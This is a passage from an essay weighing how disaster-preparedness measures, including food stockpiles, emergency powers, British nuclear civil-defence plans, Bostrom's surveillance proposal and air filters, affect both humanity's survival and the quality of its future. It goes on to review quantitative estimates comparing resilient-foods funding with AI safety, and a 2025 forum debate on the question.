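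One of their examples is lakes in the farming districts around North America's Great Lakes, where phosphorus from fertiliser and manure washes into the water. When the water contains little phosphorus, enough oxygen remains near the bottom to keep the phosphorus in the sediment bound to iron, and the lake stays clear. If a lot of phosphorus washes in, algae multiply, die and sink. Their decay uses up the oxygen, the sediment releases its phosphorus, and more algae grow. The lake can then stay murky for as long as the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus. Both conditions sustain themselves, so a manager who wants clear water has to strengthen a clear lake's resilience but weaken a murky one's.

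Carpenter and colleagues point out that a dictatorship can also be highly resilient. A food plan that helps every government survive a famine improves the future only if the existing governments are better than the ones that would replace them. Suppose a good government leads to a future worth 0.15 and a bad one to a future worth 0.05. A famine would topple 40 per cent of governments of either kind without a food plan and 20 per cent with one. Their successors would be equally likely to be good or bad.

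The plan saves lives in every case, but its effect on K depends on how many governments are good before the famine. If 70 per cent are, the plan raises the share that are good afterwards from 62 to 66 per cent, and K rises by 0.004. If only 30 per cent are, the plan lowers the later share from 38 to 34 per cent, and K falls by 0.004. If half are, the plan changes neither the later share nor K. MacAskill's belief that the world is unusually democratic therefore supports general resilience for the world as a whole, but not strengthening a particular dictatorship.

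The ecological definition suggests a way around this problem. In the version that Carpenter and colleagues take from Gunderson and Holling, a resilient system keeps both its functions and its controls. A country's functions include growing food and treating the sick, and its controls include whoever gives the orders. The functions can continue when the controls change, since farmers with seed can go on feeding people while one government falls and another replaces it. A measure that protects only the functions is less likely to prolong a bad regime.

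Disaster researchers also ask whom resilience is for. Cutter (2016), in *Resilience to What?*, observes that different research and policy communities define resilience differently, which affects what they measure and what officials decide. Fainstein (2014), in *Resilience and Justice*, objects that talk of resilience hides conflicts and who benefits from a policy. For example, a government that feeds its capital by seizing grain from the countryside makes the capital more resilient and the villages less so.

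Similar trade-offs occur between regions and between generations. A region in drought may survive because the rest of the country sends supplies, but if many regions depend on such help, the whole country may be in danger. Iron axes helped early farmers clear more forest and grow more food, until they had cleared so much that the soil could no longer recover. Carpenter and colleagues add that only isolated societies have had to manage without outside help. On Ukara Island in East Africa, which the slave trade cut off from its neighbours, people developed labour-intensive farming that supported them until the trade ended. In a global catastrophe, every country would have to manage without outside help.

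### Emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. These usually shift power from parliament and the courts to the executive and let it restrict some civil and political rights. Though meant to protect a society, such powers can make its future worse if they outlast the danger or help a leader weaken the opposition.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A democracy with a 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, for example, would have a 7 per cent chance in a year of emergency. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of democracies over the same years, so the exact figure seems to depend on the setup of the analysis.

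In that edition they compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of democracies have leaders who want to dismantle them. These democracies have a 20 per cent chance of eroding each year, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Their leaders declare emergencies 30 per cent of the time, while other leaders do so 15 per cent of the time. Even if emergencies do no harm, 5.3 per cent of the democracies under one will erode, compared with 3.5 per cent of the others. Emergencies would then seem to increase the danger by half.

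Leaders do exploit disasters. In the early 1930s, after a hurricane devastated the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and ruled for three decades. But governments that want more power can also use emergency measures without a natural disaster. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Indian government has used emergency powers particularly in opposition-governed states, and in 2018–19 it combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

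In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, judged early on that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline and 34 at medium risk. It also found that 47 governments' emergency measures were unlikely to threaten democracy in the long run. It noted that Germany, South Korea and Taiwan had contained the disease well without giving up democratic standards.

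Later research was more reassuring about formal institutions. Attacks on them were rare, often met resistance and mostly continued trends that had begun before the pandemic. The clearest new opportunity for executives was control over huge emergency budgets, which they could spend with little oversight. The evidence suggests that emergency powers are most dangerous where democracy is already in trouble. Drafters still have reason to be careful everywhere, because they can't know who will be in office when a disaster comes.

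The evidence that emergency powers save enough lives to be worth the danger is weak. Among countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, those whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers had more deaths in disasters of the same size. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the difference. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the extra deaths. The pattern was much the same whether or not a government declared an emergency, so the constitutions may partly reflect other differences between countries.

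A short emergency is a small danger compared with a one-point gain in survival. In an earlier example, a plan that raised survival from 80 to 81 per cent would lose its whole benefit if it added 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent regime that halved the value of the future. If the plan added 10 points to the chance of one extra year of emergency rule, and such a year added three points to the chance that democracy erodes, the plan would add 0.3 points to the chance of erosion. Even if one such erosion in ten ended in a permanent worldwide regime, the plan would add only 0.03 points to the chance of that regime. But few food plans will raise survival by a whole point, and some emergencies last for many years.

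A permanent security apparatus may be more dangerous than a temporary decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a law review, considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy: by leading to emergency powers, by prompting the state to build up its means of repression, and by encouraging populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. By the same reasoning, critics of a preparedness programme should look at the agencies, databases and police units it would create as well as the powers it would allow in a crisis.

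Some preparation makes emergency rule less likely. A government with full granaries has less need to seize crops or ration fuel, and if doctors stop a disease early, nobody has a reason to close parliament over it. Seed stores and emergency laws both count as preparedness, but they can have opposite effects on the concentration of power.

### British plans for governing after a nuclear war

From the end of the Second World War until 1968, British civil defence was meant to keep the government going and help the public survive in a nuclear war. The government revived it in 1972. Under the war plans described by PoliticsHome, the government would respond to rising tension by issuing pre-printed ration cards, emptying the hospitals, having the police close motorways so that troops could move, and advising people to stay where they were. Parliament would dissolve itself, and regional commissioners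 would disperse to bunkers with ministers and civil servants and take total control.

Each commissioner would have full powers over the region's internal affairs, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s*. By the 1970s the plan also included sub-regional commissioners, who would be in charge during the first phase after an attack. According to Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*, ordinary democratic government was supposed to continue before an attack, and regional government would take over once central government stopped working in its usual places.

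British Online Archives' *A threat of the utmost gravity to our survival as a nation* describes papers from 1954 and 1955 in which planners expected millions of deaths and survivors who were isolated, starving and prone to panic and potentially violence. The planners admitted that nobody could forecast how the country would react. They may have been too gloomy, since later studies of civil wars found that victims often cooperated more within their own communities. Planners who expect a mob will plan for policing, when they might have planned to supply local groups if they had expected neighbours to help each other.

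The legal definition of civil defence covered measures against attack by a foreign power. "Home defence" also covered the use of coercion or military force against threats from inside the country. Arnold (2014), in *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack*, quotes an official who assured colleagues in 1982 that for practical purposes the two terms meant the same thing. Brian Martin, a social scientist active in the peace movement, writes that British governments prepared specifically to ensure the survival of the state, which included controlling the population.

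Planners could reasonably reply that a parliament can't meet in a ruined capital and that somebody has to distribute food. A written plan may also be safer than leaving power to the nearest officer with soldiers. Nobody used the British plans, so they are evidence of what the government intended but not of what emergency rule would have done. Britain remained a democracy during the decades the plans existed, so drafting them didn't by itself bring about the rule they described.

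The benefit to the public was doubtful. The Institute of Historical Research's *Civil defence a nuclear smokescreen* (2010), a short notice of a book by the historian Matthew Grant, reports that anti-nuclear campaigns and lack of money forced the government to admit that any preparations it could afford would make no effective difference in an atomic attack. If so, the commissioners might have been left governing a population they could do little to feed or shelter. Such a plan protects the means of controlling a country but hardly any of the country's functions. Its existential impact would be close to zero, and its trajectory impact would depend almost entirely on how the commissioners behaved and whether they gave up their powers.

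### Whether protection invites danger

Many peace campaigners refused to discuss surviving a nuclear war because they feared that doing so would make such a war more acceptable. A reader of Martin's essay thought that planning for survival contradicted campaigning for a world without nuclear weapons and created a false sense of security. Arnold quotes Grant's view that British governments needed "to present an image of a 'survivable' nuclear war", which is what the campaigners suspected.

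Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected. In the best-known dispute about it, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that compulsory safety equipment had led American drivers to drive more dangerously, which cancelled the lives saved and put pedestrians at greater risk. Later studies have mostly found that seat-belt laws save lives on balance. We can't infer much about nuclear war from either result, because drivers choose how much risk to take every day and benefit from speed, while a leader may face that choice only once and have little to gain from taking the risk.

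Civil defence can raise or lower the chance of war. Arnold describes four functions it served at different times: humanitarian, political, insurance and deterrent. A country that could survive an attack might be more willing to retaliate, which could discourage the attack. It might also take greater risks in a crisis, or appear to its enemy to be preparing to strike. The British government never decided which message it wanted to send. Grant argues in *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957* that the White Paper, a statement of defence policy, failed to reconcile civil defence with deterrence. It stressed how destructive nuclear weapons were but didn't justify its cuts to civil defence.

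The British record gives little support to the fear that civil defence makes the public complacent. Official and unofficial accounts of nuclear war became more fatalistic over time, and campaigners used the government's own plans against it. Raymond Briggs's picture book *When the Wind Blows* follows an elderly couple who trust the official advice and die of radiation sickness. Martin hopes, though this is speculation, that preparation could reduce the danger, because citizens who planned for survival together might start to question the system that made them so vulnerable. It's also hard to separate cause from effect. Arnold concludes that nuclear civil defence existed wholly as a reaction to international events, so governments prepared most when they already feared war.

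Leaders decide whether to go to war, so the effect on them matters more than the effect on the public. Bunkers for leaders seem more likely to make them reckless than seed stores for farmers, because a bunker removes a personal risk of going to war. Protection for everyone gives leaders less of an advantage over the public, though it may still make war seem less terrible to a leader who cares about the population.

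In an earlier example, nuclear war had a 20 per cent chance of happening and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a food plan halved the chance of extinction. Compensation would make the plan raise the risk of extinction only if it made war more than twice as likely. If the plan prevented a quarter of the deaths in a war, compensation would have to make war more than a third more likely to increase expected deaths. Few people would expect a seed store to make war that much more likely.

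The value of a surviving future is more vulnerable to compensation than the chance of survival is. If nuclear war lowers that value by 5 per cent, and the food plan repairs none of the damage, any increase in the chance of war lowers K. If the chance of war rises from 20 to 22 per cent, the risk of extinction still falls from 0.1 to 0.055 per cent, an existential impact of about 0.000045 with K starting at 0.10. But K falls by 0.0001, and with survival at 80 per cent the trajectory impact is −0.00008. The plan would therefore do more harm than good, even though it made extinction less likely. On these figures, it breaks even if war becomes about 6 per cent more likely, rising from 20 to 21.2 per cent. If the plan also prevented a tenth of the damage that war does to values and institutions, the rise to 22 per cent would leave K almost unchanged.

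Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, depends on the danger. People can't make an asteroid strike or a volcanic eruption more likely by feeling safe, though a government with a food plan might spend less on deflecting asteroids. In a pandemic, people who feel protected may meet more often and spread the disease further, but seeing friends is also valuable. Risk compensation is therefore a weaker objection to a food plan for many disasters than to a shelter programme designed only for nuclear war.

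### Watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a danger that might justify far more control than a famine or a war would. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. But there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a hypothetical world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning physics there wouldn't keep the secret for long, and nobody could collect all the glass and metal in the world.

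Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade, so it includes many catastrophes short of extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

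If mass destruction became easy enough, a few people could cause it. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might want to destroy a city and be impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive.

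"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", that could stop individuals from causing mass destruction. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. Officers review whatever it flags and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and it might save more than that by reducing ordinary crime. Some dangers would also require a global authority to enforce the rules everywhere, since a single country that refused to take part could let a deadly virus loose on the rest.

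Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use such powers to prevent rebellion, that people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He does not judge overall whether the protection would be worth it. The global authority resembles the strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, but it also has a device for watching every citizen.

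Suppose the system raised the probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.85, but anyone who captured it could establish a permanent regime under which the future was half as good. The system would be worthwhile as long as the total chance of capture stayed below about 12 per cent. If the chance were 0.1 per cent each year, the total would reach that limit in about 125 years. Shutting the system down before then would end both the danger of capture and the protection. An expiry date works well for rationing because famines end, but it works badly here because the black ball is an invention that nobody can forget.

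The choice is harder because a surveillance system would take years to build, while the world might have only hours or days between a discovery and its first use. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that nobody can use it without permission from several independent parties.

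He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by making a worse one unnecessary. For example, if governments would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of building a system in panic after an attack, and that system would have a 30 per cent chance of capture, the overall risk of capture would be 15 per cent. A careful system with a 10 per cent chance of capture would be safer. But if the chance of a system being built in panic were only 20 per cent, the overall risk without the careful system would be 6 per cent, and building the careful system would make tyranny more likely. Whether the system's trajectory impact is positive or negative therefore depends on what governments would have done without it.

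*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether technology has to keep developing. The first point is a good reply if using the weapon takes a skilled team, but not if one person can use it alone. Bostrom also proposes narrower measures against biological weapons, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine to make it. These measures would cover fewer dangers than the Panopticon but would monitor far fewer people.

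### Protection without a central controller

Another way to deal with a deadly virus is to make it harder to catch. Filters can remove many airborne germs from a room without anyone monitoring the people in it, and they work whether the germs came from a laboratory, a terrorist or a bat. An outbreak grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If that number is 2.5, a single case leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air prevented 40 per cent of infections, the number would fall to 1.5 and the tenth round would bring about 58 cases. Preventing 60 per cent would stop the growth.

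Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours technologies of this kind, which help people defend themselves without giving anyone power over everyone else. Bostrom likewise wants inventors to develop protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, before the destructive ones they guard against. He and Buterin differ mainly in what they would consider when defence falls short. Bostrom doubts that any technology could protect people from easy nuclear explosions, and he thinks destruction may keep its advantage over defence in some fields however advanced technology becomes.

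Air filters do little against a disease that spreads through water or insects, and they help only after someone has released the virus. People can also buy too few of them, because the buyer gets only part of the benefit. If a filter costs a shop owner 100, saves the owner 60 and saves customers and their families 90, it is worth buying overall, but the owner would lose 40 by buying it. A subsidy or a building code could solve that problem. Decentralised protection may therefore need some government involvement, though a ventilation inspector has much less power than an officer who can listen to every conversation.

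Filters would mostly affect survival and would hardly threaten the quality of the future. They could even improve it by preventing pandemics that would otherwise damage trust or give leaders a reason to declare an emergency. An advocate of Flourishing can support filters without estimating the chance of a permanent tyranny, but whether they should support the Panopticon depends on that estimate.

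### Four features that matter

These examples suggest four questions about a preparedness measure: who controls it, whether it expires, whether someone could use it against people, and who shares the benefits. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Who controls it | Whether it ends by itself | Use against people | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed kept by farmers | Many people | No, if they keep renewing it | Difficult | Anyone they feed |
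| Emergency rationing law | The executive | Only if the law has an expiry date | Possible, by withholding food | Everyone, if officials are fair |
| British regional commissioners | A few officials | Only if they hand power back | Easy | The state, and perhaps survivors |
| High-tech Panopticon | Police and whoever directs them | No, while the danger lasts | Easy | Everyone, unless someone captures it |
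| Air filters | Building owners | They wear out | Difficult | Anyone who breathes the air, and their contacts |

Even a harmless good like grain can give its holder power, because whoever controls the only store can starve opponents. Suppose a store has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable because of theft, decay or a hostile governor. Splitting the grain among ten stores, each with the same chance, leaves the expected amount of available food unchanged but almost eliminates the chance of having none, provided the stores fail independently. If one ministry controls all ten, they may all be unavailable at once.

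Requiring several bodies to agree makes misuse less likely, but it can also block legitimate use. If three independent bodies each have a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to misuse a surveillance system, the chance that all three will agree is only 0.8 per cent. But if each has a 90 per cent chance of approving its use in a real emergency, all three will approve it only 73 per cent of the time. And if one president appoints all three, they may act as a single body, which would raise the chance of misuse back towards 20 per cent.

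A government should put expiry dates on the powers it uses to prepare, not on its supplies. It can let its authority to seize crops lapse each year and still keep the granary full. The information it collects needs limits too, since police could use a register of how many people to feed at each address to find those people. Officials could reduce that danger by storing only the number of people in each household, though this would allow more fraud.

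Broad sharing of benefits reduces two of the dangers described earlier. If leaders and the public depend on the same food plan, leaders have no private refuge that might tempt them to take risks. If the plan includes other countries, a surplus is less likely to be used as a weapon. But broad sharing doesn't make a measure safe by itself, since the Panopticon might protect everyone from mass murder and still leave them under the same ruler.

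Designs that protect the quality of the future may save fewer lives. Imagine that a central food store would raise survival from 0.80 to 0.81 but would lower K from 0.100 to 0.099, because a regime might use it to entrench itself. Scattered stores would be harder to inspect and would raise survival only to 0.808, but they would not change K. A strict follower of Maxipok would choose the central store, even though it adds only 0.00019 in total value and the scattered stores add 0.0008.

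## What quantitative models and expert estimates say

The figures for the stockpile's effect on survival and on the quality of the future were illustrative, but a few researchers have tried to estimate such effects for real programmes. The most detailed attempt, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), compares spending on resilient foods with spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, need little or no sunlight. About $100 million would pay for research, development and planning, but not for the food itself.

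### The resilient-foods model

Denkenberger and colleagues used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (here up to 32,000) to produce a range of results. For each kind of disaster, the yearly benefit of being prepared is roughly the product of three numbers: the chance of the disaster in a year, the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. Multiplying this by the number of years the preparation stays useful and dividing by its cost gives the benefit per dollar.

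There are two versions. One combines Denkenberger's inputs with a survey of researchers, and the other uses the judgement of his co-author Anders Sandberg. These are the average values:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the US | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
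| Long-term potential lost in the war | 42% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost in the 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the shortfall's loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

In the survey version, preparing for nuclear war saves 0.6 × 0.42 × 0.30, or 0.076 per cent of humanity's potential each year, and preparing for the smaller shortfalls saves another 0.117 per cent. The total of 0.19 per cent is close to the 0.2 per cent that Denkenberger and colleagues report for preparing one year sooner. Sandberg's inputs give 0.007 per cent, also close to the reported 0.008.

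The yearly benefit differs about 25-fold between the two versions, and more than half of the benefit in the survey version comes from the smaller shortfalls. The survey's two examples of possible causes were a war between India and Pakistan and an eruption like the one behind the cold summer of 1816. An average loss of 13 per cent is hard to believe for events of that size. With a 3 per cent chance each year, about three would occur in a century, and together they would destroy about a third of everything humanity could achieve. Sandberg's estimate of 0.03 per cent fits better with the view that long-term damage rises much faster than immediate damage.

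Denkenberger and colleagues also make a deduction for risk compensation, which they call moral hazard. They start from the discovery of nuclear winter, which raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 per cent before the Cold War ended, which may have cut the damage of a war by 10 per cent. They reason that if a tenfold rise in expected harm had so small an effect, a plan that reduced expected harm should have a small one too, and they estimate a loss of about 1 per cent of the plan's benefit. The survey version uses 4 per cent to be cautious. But the calculation is based on how many weapons governments keep, which is a poor guide to how ready a leader would be to use them in a crisis.

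### Who answered the survey

ALLFED sent the questions to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risk, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the article. With eight replies, one person who answered 90 per cent instead of 10 would raise the average by ten points.

The survey listed several ways a catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential: extinction, a permanent loss of industry or of cities, worse human values that made further catastrophes more likely, and worse values built into AGI. Respondents gave one combined percentage for all of them. An earlier version of the model had counted only the collapse of civilisation without recovery, until the researchers realised there were other routes to long-term harm.

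Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge likely biases. People who work on resilient foods may overestimate both the harm of nuclear war and the benefit of the foods. The questions also assumed that a war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would recover some of it. However, the estimated loss of potential from nuclear war is broadly in line with other guesses, since 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks global problems, had put it at 30 per cent.

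### The comparison with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues adapted their estimate for AI safety from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. With their inputs, the average loss from an AI catastrophe is about 5 per cent of humanity's potential. They assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. After allowing for diminishing returns and for the further researchers each newcomer attracts, they estimated that one more researcher would avert about 0.02 per cent of the bad outcomes, at a cost of $6 million over a career. The comparison assumes that AI safety will receive $3 billion anyway.

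| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: average benefit relative to AI safety, and confidence that food is better | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 3 or 4 times, 93% |

"Confidence" here is the share of the model's random draws in which food does more good per dollar. It reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the whole approach is wrong, which Denkenberger and colleagues consider the larger problem. Their companion study on disasters that knock out electricity and industry, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, finds a smaller advantage for preparation, with 50 to 88 per cent confidence after about $40 million of spending.

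Published figures for the 100 millionth dollar differ slightly. The article's abstract gives 86 per cent for the survey version, but its results and conclusion give 84, as does the abstract of the accepted manuscript of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. ALLFED's summary of Denkenberger and colleagues gives "at least 84%". The 86 also appears in the abstract of Denkenberger's 2021 preprint, so it is probably left over from an earlier run of the model. The two-point difference matters little because one input differs more than 400-fold between the model's two versions.

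The AI side of the comparison is more out of date. Denkenberger and colleagues cited GPT-3 as a sign of how general AI had become, and reported that AGI safety received about $10 million a year. They also noted that AGI would make food preparations useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology. If AGI arrived in five years, preparations that would have been useful for 20 years would do a quarter as much good. If the risk from AI were also twice what they assumed, which would bring it close to Ord's 10 per cent, food's advantage would shrink to an eighth of their estimate. The next dollar spent on food would still do about 50 times as much good in the survey version as a dollar spent on AI safety, but the 100 millionth would do slightly less good than a dollar spent on AI safety. A larger AI safety field would increase food's advantage, because each new researcher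 would add less.

Denkenberger and colleagues call their result robust because AI safety came out ahead only when they set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's. But someone may have a single reason to lower several inputs at once, which weakens the case for robustness. For example, a person who thinks that only extinction has permanent effects would lower the estimated losses from both nuclear war and smaller shortfalls.

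### How much of the gain comes from survival

The model's gain combines existential and trajectory impact. Extinction and permanent collapse count mainly as existential impact, while worse values are mostly trajectory impact. The survey answers can't be separated this way afterwards, but Ord's estimates allow a rough split. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1 per cent and the chance of a full-scale war at 5 per cent, which implies that about one such war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe.

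If so, a war would take away 2 per cent of humanity's potential through existential catastrophe. The other 40 of the survey's 42 points would have to come from the war making surviving futures about 41 per cent less valuable. Existential impact would then account for only about 5 per cent of the gain from preparing for nuclear war in the survey version, and about 29 per cent (2 points out of 7) in Sandberg's. But respondents may have thought nuclear war far more likely to end humanity's prospects than Ord does, which would make the existential share larger.

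A strict follower of Maxipok can apply the same assumption to the comparison with AI safety. If the smaller shortfalls cause no existential catastrophes, only the 2 per cent loss from nuclear war counts, and the yearly benefit in the survey version falls from 0.19 to 0.0036 per cent, about a fiftieth as much. The next dollar for resilient foods would still do seven or eight times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, but the 100 millionth dollar would do only about a ninth as much. In Sandberg's version, the next dollar would do about 28 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, and the 100 millionth would do about the same amount.

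On these figures, averting existential catastrophe is enough to justify starting a resilient-foods programme. It may not be enough to justify funding the whole programme, because most of the case for the later spending depends on how good the surviving futures are. This conclusion has all the weaknesses of the original model, and it leaves out the possibility that a smaller food shortage leads to a nuclear war.

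### Grilo's estimate and the weight of democracy

Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the effects of preparation on the long-term future are good. Grilo (2023), in *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, did not. He estimated the gain if the world fully prevented the food shortages caused by nuclear war or volcanic eruptions between 2024 and 2100. His average is 37.2 basis points, or 0.372 per cent of the future's present value, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of −73.1 to 199. (A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent. A slightly different version, 37.8 with a range of −73.7 to 201, has also appeared in forum discussion.)

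Grilo started with a forecast from users of the site Metaculus, who gave an 11 per cent chance of global nuclear war before 2070, and extended it to 17.5 per cent by 2100. He estimated that a war between NATO and Russia would send an average of about 28 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, after adjusting for expected changes in the number of warheads. His earlier post, *Future benefits of mitigating food shocks*, put the gain from preventing the famine caused by 27 million tonnes at 1.67 per cent of the future's value. Multiplying that by 17.5 per cent gives 29 basis points, most of his total. He put the chance of a very large volcanic eruption at one in six but expected it to do far less damage.

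The 1.67 per cent figure depends on a series of assumptions about politics. Grilo scored countries on social and economic conditions, chiefly using V-Dem's main democracy index. He averaged the scores, giving more weight to countries with larger economies because he took economic output as a sign of influence on the future. Preventing famine raises output, which changes the weights and, in his model, also improves the scores.

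The range includes harm mainly because Grilo allowed a 25 per cent chance that higher scores on these measures make the future worse. If the harm in those cases were as large as the benefit in the others, the average gain would be halved. He put the chance that preventing the famine would do long-term harm at 41 per cent for 5 million tonnes of soot and 26 per cent for 150 million tonnes.

He estimates that preventing famine only in the United States gains 45.2 basis points, more than preventing it everywhere, while preventing it only in China loses 44.9. He also estimates that national food plans do harm on average in 59 of the 145 countries he considered.

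A small example shows how these results arise. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have an economy of 10, with democracy scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and famine would halve both economies. The average score, weighted by economic size, is 0.5 with or without the famine. Feeding only the democracy raises it to 0.6, and feeding only the autocracy lowers it to 0.4. Feeding both leaves it at 0.5, so a plan that saves everyone appears to achieve nothing unless prosperity improves the scores. Multiplying each score by the size of the economy and adding the results instead gives 5 with no plan, 6 if only the autocracy is fed, 9 if only the democracy is fed, and 10 if both are. Grilo was unsure which method was better.

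A reader, Stan Pinsent, found the result concerning and pointed out that people don't usually hesitate to fight tropical diseases in dictatorships. Grilo agreed that most people would disagree with his model, but thought a world with a much larger undemocratic superpower would probably be worse in the long run. The averaging method accounts for the danger of entrenching bad governments, but it is a weak basis for choosing whom to feed because it leaves out the trust a country could lose by letting its neighbours starve, and the wars that might follow.

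The gain Grilo estimates is almost entirely trajectory impact, because he thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction and chose his measures accordingly. He compares it with Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war, which is 7.7 basis points over the same 77 years. If the probability of survival starts at 80 per cent, removing all of that risk would raise the value of the future by about 9.6 basis points. The two gains total about 47 basis points, and trajectory impact makes up about 79 per cent of that. The share would be higher if preventing famine removed only part of the existential risk from nuclear war, and lower to the extent that Ord's figure already includes wars that end in permanent tyranny.

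But 0.372 per cent is far below the 2 per cent rise in quality assumed for the stockpile. If the stockpile raised K only from 0.10 to 0.10037 while raising survival by one percentage point, its trajectory impact would be about 0.0003, less than a quarter of the total. Grilo's estimate is also for completely preventing food shortages, which no affordable programme would achieve. He calculates that a $10 million project would have to deliver about a thousandth of that benefit to compete with other long-term uses of the money.

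### Estimates that leave out the distant future

Some estimates don't depend on P or K. CEARCH, a group that compares charitable causes, evaluated campaigns to persuade a few important governments to prepare for agricultural crises. It estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or one per $170 or so. When it also counted illness and economic damage, it put the benefit at about 30 times that of a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

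Denkenberger and colleagues cite an even wider range for the 10 per cent shortfalls, from $0.20 to $400 per life saved. They think humanitarian aid budgets could pay for resilient foods at those prices without anyone accepting their claims about the distant future. CEARCH's estimate depends on governments acting on the advice, and both estimates depend on how likely the disasters are. But if either is right within a factor of ten, the programme would be worth its cost to people who count only benefits to the present generation.

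### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, held a week-long debate on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". According to *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two aims. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world of flourishing digital minds would not count as extinction even if AI had killed every human.

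The organisers treated preventing extinction and increasing the value of the future as mutually exclusive aims, so the second covered only improvements made by other means. They counted a permanent dictatorship as a bad future, not as extinction. Voters placed their icons on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Anyone on the forum could vote. The guests invited to a written discussion were MacAskill, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John, the independent researcher Michael St Jules and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. *Best of: Existential Choices Week* shows the final distribution of votes as a picture. The votes displayed next to comments partly indicate opinion. Of 21 prominent commenters, 16 disagreed with the statement and five agreed. Their average vote was about −37 on a scale from −100 (full disagreement)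 to 100 (full agreement). In the forum's debate on animal welfare and global health, commenters had voted much like everyone else, but that may not hold for a different topic or such a small group.

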